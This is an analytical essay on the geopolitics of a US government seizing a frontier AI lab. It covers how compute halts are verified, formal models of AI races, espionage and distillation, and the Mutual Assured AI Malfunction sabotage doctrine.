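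Research on how to do this has grown quickly. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that declared computing is what the operator says it is and checking that there is no undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that record things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

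Governments could start using the human sources fairly soon. The technical sources need much more work, and a determined state could probably evade them today. Many of the devices don't exist yet, or no one has seriously tried to break them. The difficulty is unusual because the chip designer, the data centre's owner and the user might all be helping the same government to cheat.

A complete halt is easier to verify than a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that where monitoring leaves doubt, the operator can cut power to a whole facility and inspectors can keep checking that it stays off. That would work well for a lab whose owners wanted nothing to run, but it would be awkward for a government that wanted to keep studying the dangerous model or let other customers use the chips.

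Some proposals would allow useful work to continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers slowing the connections between chips, so that the chips could still run models for users but could not easily train a large model together. Existing technology could probably do this, though the approach has many drawbacks and advances in distributed training may weaken it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a cluster's chips were used. It leaves open which uses a treaty should allow and how to check that a declared use complies.

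Baker and colleagues also consider AI auditors, which could examine confidential code and then have their memories wiped. Rendall and colleagues think AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. But Beijing would have to trust the auditor, and each country would have an obvious reason to suspect a model made by the other.

Inspectors at the seized lab could not rule out a second lab elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, a computer classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. A cluster of 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

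These results also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips.

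*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but could hide them much more easily in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Aluminium smelters are good hiding places because they already need enormous amounts of electricity, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might have to visit all of them.

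A racing government with hidden sites would give up less by staging a halt. The earlier figure of 86 per cent assumed that only 5 per cent of racing governments would stage an inspected halt. If secret data centres raised this to 35 per cent, the halt would be only twice as likely from a safety-minded government as from a racing one. Beijing's estimate of the chance that the seizure was meant for safety would then rise to just 46 per cent, the same as after the speech.

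Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after inspectors found a violation. Those problems could easily hold up an agreement for longer than the engineering would. A government in a crisis would have to rely on whatever it could arrange in a few weeks, probably power cuts, resident inspectors and interviews.

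### A true motive that doesn't last

Verification can establish that a lab has stopped, but not how long it will stay stopped. Engineers can save a partly trained model and continue later, and chips work again once power is restored. If the staff remained nearby, a lab might resume within weeks.

Permanent inspectors would warn Beijing if the lab restarted a training run it had stopped. If the run took thousands of chips several months, a report on the first day of the restart would give Beijing some time to respond. The warning would be less useful if the lab had been close to finishing when it stopped, or if it could copy the saved model to a secret site.

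As a further safeguard, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise. They call this a reducible cost, meaning one that a state bears at the start and recovers by keeping its word. They admit that the idea is far outside normal policy. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a United States with very powerful AI might take them back.

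The president might also change. Patell and Guest call it a type shift when a rival judges a government's intentions correctly, but the government or its intentions then change. Suppose Beijing is 86 per cent sure that the seizure was for safety, and thinks a safety-minded Washington has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the halt in place for the next few years. If a government that seized the lab for speed would never hold back, the chance of restraint is 0.86 × 0.8, or about 69 per cent, which is just enough for Beijing to hold back too. If the chance of keeping the halt is only 70 per cent, the chance of restraint falls to about 60 per cent, and Beijing races even though it is still 86 per cent sure that the seizure was for safety.

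A law that only Congress could repeal would make a sudden restart harder, though a later Congress could still repeal it. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on reassurance between adversaries, argues that policymakers believe leaders who risk their own political position by giving up some control over domestic politics. A president who let Congress or an independent board block a restart would fit that description better than one who issued an executive order and could withdraw it at any time.

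Beijing might not need a permanent guarantee. As Patell and Guest point out, a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. A believable two-year halt might be enough for Chinese leaders who thought their own labs were two years behind. American officials would be much less happy with the arrangement because it would give China time to catch up.

### Mixed motives and private cover

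Washington is more likely to want to stop one dangerous model and still stay ahead of China than to want only safety or only speed. The calculations so far have left out this mixed motive. Such a government might sincerely let inspectors confirm that the model was off but refuse any limit on the next one. Beijing would be right to believe the halt, but it shouldn't take it as a sign of general restraint. It would learn more by proposing a specific limit on future training and seeing whether Washington accepted it.

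Rewarding cooperation can make it weaker evidence of a state's motives. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* finds that the more reliably a state rewards cooperation, the more reason a hostile rival has to fake it. If Beijing promised to stop its own labs as soon as an American one stopped, Washington would gain a great deal from faking a halt if it was trying to race ahead. Beijing could reduce that incentive by matching American steps only after inspectors had checked them, but it would then lose some of the immediate benefit of a mutual slowdown.

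A government that wanted to race might also avoid a seizure. It could give private labs contracts, fast permits for power stations and help with security without changing who owns them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that AI companies' motives may differ from those of their home state, so a foreign analyst could easily mistake a company's plan for a government's or overlook the government's role in it. Chinese military researchers have tended to make the first mistake. Patell and Guest cite a study showing that these researchers consistently treated the abilities of DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

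One US department could sincerely halt work at the seized lab while another paid its competitors to speed up, so a halt at one site can be weak evidence of national policy. An inspection agreement that covered only state-owned computers would leave companies free to race on private ones, and almost all the leading US labs' computers are privately owned.

### Would it help to invite everyone?

Some people who favour nationalization hope to avoid a race by making the state's lab a project for all humanity, with scientists from every country. Chinese researchers inside it would be better witnesses than visiting inspectors, because they would know which models the lab was training and would notice if the best engineers disappeared. A government that wanted an American monopoly would have to give up much of its secrecy to imitate this.

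A government that seized a lab out of fear might also refuse to run it as a joint project with other countries. Officials who took a model because it could help people break into networks or build weapons would be reluctant to teach hundreds of foreigners how it worked. Klaus Fuchs, one of the foreign scientists on the Manhattan Project, gave its bomb design to Moscow. If a joint project later collapsed, every member would be better prepared to race.

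Suppose a government that seized a lab for safety would open it to all nations with probability 0.1, and one that seized it for speed would do so with probability 0.01. If Beijing initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the motive was safety, an invitation would raise that to about 81 per cent. A refusal would lower it only to about 28 per cent, so Chinese officials should treat a refusal as weak evidence of a racing motive.

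In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) prefers a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, which he thinks could be more legitimate and peaceful than a purely national project. Its last stage would bring agreements with adversaries, including monitoring to reassure them that there were no secret clusters. But China would be outside it until then, and Belfield would also deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. Beijing could reasonably see a larger American bloc with more computers, and an offer of access only at the end would resemble the sequence Moscow rejected in the Baruch Plan.

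Washington could let Chinese and other foreign scientists join the teams that test the seized lab's models for danger, without giving them the weights. This seems more practical than opening the whole lab, and a government that feared its own model would have less to lose from it. A racing government would find the arrangement harder to sustain, because the visitors would expect to test each new model and would notice if the lab kept growing while the models it showed them did not improve.

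## What formal models say about knowing a rival's strength

A government alarmed by the seizure of a rival's lab would want to know how good that lab's models were. Researchers who model races for dangerous technologies have found that knowing a rival's strength can make a disaster more likely, even though people often overestimate their rivals and might be calmed by the truth. Unlike in the assurance game, where Beijing wondered whether Washington would hold back, both sides in these models are already racing, and each must decide how much safety to give up for speed.

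### Why ignorance can be safer

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and five quantities describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which the model picks at random between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters much more than haste, and a team gains little by cutting corners.
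- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

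In equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. That level depends on what the teams know and is at most 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | *s* = *µ* / (*en*) |
| Only its own capability | *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | The leader chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team |

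If a team that knows nothing cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a win by an equally careful rival, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

A team that knows only its own capability can be more cautious if it is strong, because it will probably win anyway. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to deter the runner-up from cutting safety to overtake it. The runner-up would have to cut enough to make up the capability gap Δ, so its AI would work with a probability below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. If it stays behind, the leader's chance of success is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as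 *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

Suppose two teams are bitter enemies, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and the stronger has a capability of 1.2. If neither team knew its own capability or its rival's, both would choose complete safety. If each knew only its own, the stronger team would choose a safety level of 0.6 and win, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities were public and the weaker team's was 1.0, the stronger team would choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent. If the weaker team's capability were only 0.4, the stronger team would choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance would fall to 20 per cent.

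Public knowledge of the teams' capabilities therefore lowers the chance of disaster when one team is far ahead, but raises it when the teams are close. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Race | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
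| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Public knowledge of capabilities usually does more harm than good because the conditions for disaster arise more often. When capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak, but when they are public, even two strong teams can drive each other to recklessness if they are close in capability. In the third row, however, where enmity is moderate and the technology rewards haste, public knowledge is safer.

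In the model, the most dangerous case is never the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but such complete ignorance is hard to arrange. In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" could argue that AI researchers did not know their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. A government that had just taken over a frontier lab would know much more than those researchers did.

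### Adding luck to the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete, and each one's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. If one state is ahead in performance by *d*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one in the 2013 model.

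More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety has a larger effect on who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In a simulation with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal, so two states that discover they are level have little reason to cut corners, and a state that discovers it is far behind stops taking risks it might have taken if it hadn't known.

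Nobody can measure *m* directly, but researchers' uncertainty is a clue to its value. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much closer an extra year of effort would bring a country. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race had become more decisive, and that this helps explain why the Americans went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's earlier worry that it might ignite the atmosphere.

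Four historical cases illustrate how information affects a race. One is the imaginary "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind but couldn't check, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead in satellites, and the Americans hurried to launch their own within four months. By contrast, states such as Argentina and Brazil could see how far behind the nuclear powers they were, and chose not to race.

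South Africa is the least convincing of the four cases. It secretly built six nuclear bombs without setting off a race, which the authors attribute to secrecy and a small gap with a capable leader. But the gap was large, because the superpowers had thousands of warheads, and they would have had little reason to race South Africa even if they had known everything about its program. The four cases also involve very different dangers, since a failed satellite launch in 1957 threatened nobody outside the launch site.

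### The laggard's gamble

Both models give each side a single decision, so neither side can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) spreads the race over many rounds. Two states slowly gain knowledge of a technology with three levels. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of disaster. A state that reaches the top level can deploy the technology safely, which gives both sides a reason to be patient.

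Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e* and a disaster is worth −1. A simplified version with one decision, in which *e* is 0.6, shows how a state's position affects its choice. A state with a usable system can deploy it now, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 70 per cent chance that the race continues. If its system is weak, the chance of winning is only 2 per cent, but the chance of disaster is still 10 per cent.

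| The state's position | Chance of winning later | Value of waiting | Value of deploying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, with a weak system | 0% | −0.60 | −0.63 |
| Behind, with a usable system | 0% | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| Level, with a usable system | 50% | −0.30 | −0.31 |

Only the state in the middle row gambles. The state far behind would risk a disaster for almost nothing, and the state level with its rival has a good chance of winning if it is patient. Stafford and colleagues compare the three states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck don't want to be caught cheating, and those far behind have given up, but a runner who is a little too far back may see a shortcut as the only way to win.

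The leader chooses differently because waiting is worth more to it. It is closer to the safe version and can often hold back while it learns. But if the laggard is desperate, the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Narrowing the gap between rivals therefore has a different effect here than in the 2013 model. When enmity is high and the laggard has a usable system, the race becomes safer as the laggard catches up. It becomes more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the laggard's system is poor, because a state that had been waiting now has a reason to deploy.

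Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one simulation with enmity at 0.3, both states held back their most powerful system when deploying it carried more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, but always deployed it when the chance was below about 17 per cent. Safety research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This complicates the suggestion by Rendall and colleagues that rival governments share methods for controlling AI. Sharing looks better when enmity is high, since states would then deploy their most powerful systems anyway.

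Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half but raised their own risk of a setback. Players made more unsafe moves when they were behind, and especially after their opponent had made one.

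The evidence that being behind has an effect is fairly weak. The researchers had planned to test whether higher risk made people more careful, and found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. They analysed the players' positions only afterwards, and the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries.

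### Warnings, hidden progress and the decision to stop

Recent models deal with how information gets out. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a lab that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning helps others protect themselves, but it also lets a competitor infer that the lab has probably made progress, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

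In Ding's numerical example, the competitor initially sees a 22 per cent chance that the lab has reached an important milestone. Confirmed evidence of danger raises this to 70 per cent. The competitor fully believes the warning, and the danger makes speeding up less attractive, but the higher chance that the lab has reached the milestone outweighs this. The value to the competitor of speeding up rises from −1.4 to +1, so it speeds up.

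The result depends on the competitor still having a chance to catch up. If the lab's lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage the competitor. When labs can choose whether to warn, the most advanced keep quiet more often because they have the most to lose. In one version of the example, the competitor speeds up after 61 per cent of public warnings. If labs can also confidentially warn those who can fix the problem, the figure falls to about 8 per cent.

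A government could tell software companies about a flaw confidentially, but it could hardly seize a famous company in secret. A seizure on safety grounds would therefore resemble a public warning, and officials acting out of sincere fear of the model might persuade Beijing that it was worth having.

A rival also needs to know whether the other side has stopped, not just how strong it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the news travels too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

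When the firms have only moderate trust in each other's good sense, speeding up monitoring can at first make things worse, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection removes this temptation.

In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the two economists let firms pause, restart, and hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for both to keep to a safe pace. They think the results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies.

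These findings are compatible with the 2013 result. A state can become less careful when it learns that a rival is close, but it can also find it worthwhile to stop once it knows the rival has stopped. After a seizure, Washington might do better to let Beijing verify a halt than to publish test scores showing exactly how good the model was.

### What a seizure would do to Beijing's estimates

A seizure would probably make Beijing suspect that a breakthrough was near, and classification would then keep it from learning whether one had happened. Chinese leaders would still know roughly how good their own models were, but their latest information about American models would be alarming and increasingly out of date.

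In the simplified example, a state with a usable system waits only if it has at least a 44 per cent chance of winning later. Suppose Beijing puts its chance at 50 per cent before the seizure and 40 per cent after it. Beijing would then deploy a system it had not finished testing, perhaps to run cyber operations or speed up its own AI research, even if the American lab had made no progress. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a rival that is unsure of its position can act like one that knows it is losing.

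Washington could correct a rival's mistaken estimate by publishing the lab's real results. This would help if the results showed that the Americans were no closer to a breakthrough than before, just as an accurate count of Soviet missiles might have calmed the US Air Force in 1957. But if Washington published only when the news was reassuring, Beijing would learn to assume the news was bad whenever Washington published nothing.

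The models disagree about what Beijing would do if it thought the race was close. In the 2013 model, a narrow gap is the most dangerous situation. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two evenly matched rivals may both wait for a safer version. Beijing's choice depends on how much time Chinese leaders think they have. Waiting for better safety methods is worth little if they expect AI to improve itself so quickly that the race will be over in months, but a near tie gives them a reason to be patient if they expect it to last a decade.

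A seizure could change that expectation too, by persuading Beijing that the route to superintelligence was now clear and that extra effort would bring victory. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this means a higher *m*. Above a certain value of *m*, public knowledge of a narrow gap does more harm than good. The seizure that made Beijing anxious for information could therefore also make it more dangerous to give Beijing exact information.

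If Beijing thought itself far behind, all three models suggest that it would have little reason to rush out a weak system, though it might still respond in other ways. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a state project creates a dilemma for its owner, because rivals may keep pace if their spies can get in and may resort to force if they can't. Another possibility is a treaty like the one described in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), in which the laggard gives up one technology in return for the leader's discoveries in others. When the rewards for winning are high, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

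### Testing the assumptions

In the three main models, the first state to finish wins and a state that finishes later gets nothing. This fits the history of nuclear weapons badly. The United States won the race for the atomic bomb in 1945, and Stalin, who knew he was far behind, built one anyway because it was still very valuable to him to have the bomb second. The models suit AI only if the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system can stop everyone else.

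This assumption also affects whether fear of disaster restrains anyone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms keep earning profits as long as they avoid disaster, and a high enough risk rules out a strategy of always racing at full speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner gains a sizeable advantage, players may race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Chinese leaders who thought an American lead would be permanent might therefore be much less cautious than leaders who expected to catch up.

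In the 2013 model and the basic version of the model with luck, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but the loser's experiments could also cause one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, both states invest less in safety, since each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit, and the risk of disaster rises.

The assumed trade-off between safety and speed is also too simple. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. Armies also want obedient AI, so some research on control would help a state win. The trade-off is more realistic for testing, which takes time and may reveal problems that delay a release.

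A more serious limitation for judging a seizure is that the models treat capability as independent of effort. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model can divide a fixed budget between safety and performance but can't enlarge it or stay out of the race. In the 2013 model, too, a team can respond to bad news only by taking more risks. Stalin, by contrast, responded to Hiroshima by moving hundreds of thousands of people into the atomic programme. These models can help predict whether a frightened rival would cut corners, but they are almost no help in predicting whether it would start a crash programme.

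The models also treat each competitor as a single decision maker. American and Chinese labs compete with companies at home as well as abroad, and a seizure could change the number of competitors. If Washington merged four labs into one and China had only one, five teams would become two. With high enmity and *µ* at 2, the average risk under public information would fall from 67 to 42 per cent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes a related result to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: dividing an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. Taking over just one lab would not bring this benefit, because the other American companies would still be racing. The seized lab might also be divided, with its new commanders wanting speed and its researchers wanting more tests.

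In the three main models, enmity is fixed and known to everyone, so no one learns anything about a rival's intentions. Patell and Guest include uncertainty about intentions in a different kind of model, where a state sees what a rival that may soon have overwhelming power has done to show restraint, then decides whether to attack it. In the 2013 formula, a leader with a lead of 0.4 can maintain a safety level of 0.8 if the runner-up's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.4 if it is 1. If a seizure raised Beijing's enmity from 0.5 to 1, by convincing it that an American victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, the chance of disaster could rise from 20 to 60 per cent, even if neither side learned more about the other's strength.

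## Espionage and sabotage as answers to a state AI project

In most of the race models, a state that learns of a rival's progress can only decide how much safety to give up. A real government can also interfere with its rival's lab. After an American seizure, Beijing might find it cheaper to steal or damage the lab's work than to start its own crash programme.

### What American labs are already losing

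Some copying doesn't require spies, because distillation uses only a model's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation going back to at least late 2024. They alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, which is a weaker charge than ordering it.

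*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and official documents. Beijing encourages distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents contain no instructions for companies to copy American models. When American officials complained to Chinese regulators in July, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments.

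An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who knew the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and gave as much credit to engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help train one of Alibaba's. They warned that relying on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

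A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. The public evidence for such thefts is much thinner. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and concluded that all the American frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Researchers at one lab joked that they worked for "the leading Chinese AI lab". Insiders also told Harris and Harris that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models.

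The public cases that Harris and Harris cite are less dramatic. In one, a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and none involves the theft of a leading model's weights. Their larger claim may well be right, but outsiders can't check it because its sources are anonymous. They think the United States needs far better security whether or not it starts a national project.

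The labs are taking precautions against espionage. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there.

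### Better guards around a richer target

A government that seized a lab could vet the staff, restrict their travel and put guards at the doors. If it also shut out customers, it would end distillation of that lab's models. The NSA would know what the lab had achieved, which it doesn't always know now. Harris and Harris point out that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does.

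But the government would also inherit the lab's existing security weaknesses. American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, and Harris and Harris expect that moving production to the United States would take years. They also report that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, whom they see as exposed to pressure from Beijing. If the government dismissed these researchers, it would lose much of the lab's talent, and some might take what they knew to Chinese companies.

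Every foreign intelligence service would also learn from a seizure which lab mattered most. If officials then gathered the best models and engineers from several companies in one place, one well-placed spy could learn what had previously required several. The army guarded Los Alamos closely, but Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

A seizure would probably improve the lab's security in the long run, but the first few months could be the most dangerous. A Chinese intelligence service that already had access to the lab would have good reason to take whatever it could before the Americans found and removed its sources.

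Beijing could not be sure that what it stole was genuine. The three American agencies advised labs to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Beria feared planted documents in 1941, and Chinese analysts would have more reason to fear them once American intelligence officers worked inside the lab. Beijing could at least test stolen weights easily by running the model.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

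A rival can steal from the leading state to keep up, or sabotage its project to slow it down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will threaten sabotage against any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. MAIM differs from the nuclear doctrine in that a state acts before its rival finishes, rather than retaliating after an attack.

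The argument depends on a chain of assumptions:

1. A state that was alone in having superintelligence could dominate all the others, including those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals understand this and can see the project coming.
3. They would rather risk a war than be dominated, or than let someone else's project escape human control.
4. They can disable the project in time.
5. The leading state, knowing all this, would rather hold back than lose its project or fight.

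Sabotage would start with small, hidden interference and could escalate to open attacks, then to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the government running the project a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against a state project to build superintelligence because rivals would see it and have reason to attack it.

Making the lab more secure could itself look threatening. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) advises states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see a drastic escalation. Harris and Harris, by contrast, want any American project to have a secure new site from the start and to work alongside operations that disrupt similar projects in rival countries. A Chinese official who saw Washington adopt that plan after a seizure would have little reason to believe its purpose was safety.

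### Why the case for racing is also a case for attack

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give a similar warning in *The Manhattan Trap*, but they start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race. Those people believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived as a sudden leap, since rivals could match gradual progress, and if it made nuclear retaliation unreliable.

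If Washington's reasons to race are sound, Chinese leaders must believe them too. They would see an American project as a threat to their country's existence, and might think a limited attack on it less dangerous than letting it succeed. They would have to act early, before the project succeeded. A stronger case for Washington to race would therefore also give Beijing more reason to stop the project by force.

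Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rival may not realize how important superintelligence is, the project may be secret, or the rival may think it can win the race itself. The first would contradict the assumption that governments are well informed. They also think a project of the required scale would be almost impossible to keep secret. Finally, a rival that expects to win must be close behind, so the United States could not count on winning.

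The first exception deserves more weight than they give it. Washington and Beijing may see AI differently, and Kyle Chan's research suggests that Chinese policymakers care more about useful AI than about AGI. An American race might be fairly safe from attack while Chinese leaders remained sceptical of AGI, but a seizure could end their scepticism. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a related dilemma for people who advise governments: the more seriously leaders take powerful AI, the more likely some are to consider striking first.

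### When sabotage would be worth the risk

Let *q* be the chance, in Beijing's view, that an American project would lead to domination if left alone. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and *w* the chance that it would start a war. If domination would cost Beijing *L* and war would cost it *W*, sabotage is worthwhile when

*qsL* > *wW*.

Suppose Beijing puts the cost of domination at 100 and the cost of war at 200. The other figures below are also invented.

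| Situation | *q* | *s* | *w* | Expected gain | Expected cost | Sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a seizure | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5 | 10 | No |
| After a seizure that suggests a breakthrough | 30% | 50% | 5% | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| The same, but sabotage usually only causes a delay | 30% | 20% | 5% | 6 | 10 | No |
| The same as the second row, but war is more likely | 30% | 50% | 10% | 15 | 20 | No |

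Sabotage is attractive only if the threat looks large, the attack is likely to work and war is unlikely. Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doubt that any of these conditions would hold.

Analysts disagree about the size of the threat. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, because dozens of warheads might survive any attempt to disable them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, and that China could probably steal a leading model if it wanted one. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

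The critics are most convincing when they doubt that sabotage would work. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that it would delay a project but not stop it, since developers can go back to a saved version of a model, and an attack on their hardware would probably reach only part of it. Even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly. Similarly, American planners in 1964 expected an attack on China's nuclear plants to gain only a few years.

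Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because it would force the rival to spend money on protection and show how seriously others took the danger. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a warning, but with it they give up much of the claim that the threat of sabotage would keep a state from building superintelligence.

On the risk of war, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also say governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. That norm looks weaker since March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already at war, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre in Virginia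 would be far more dangerous for the attacker.

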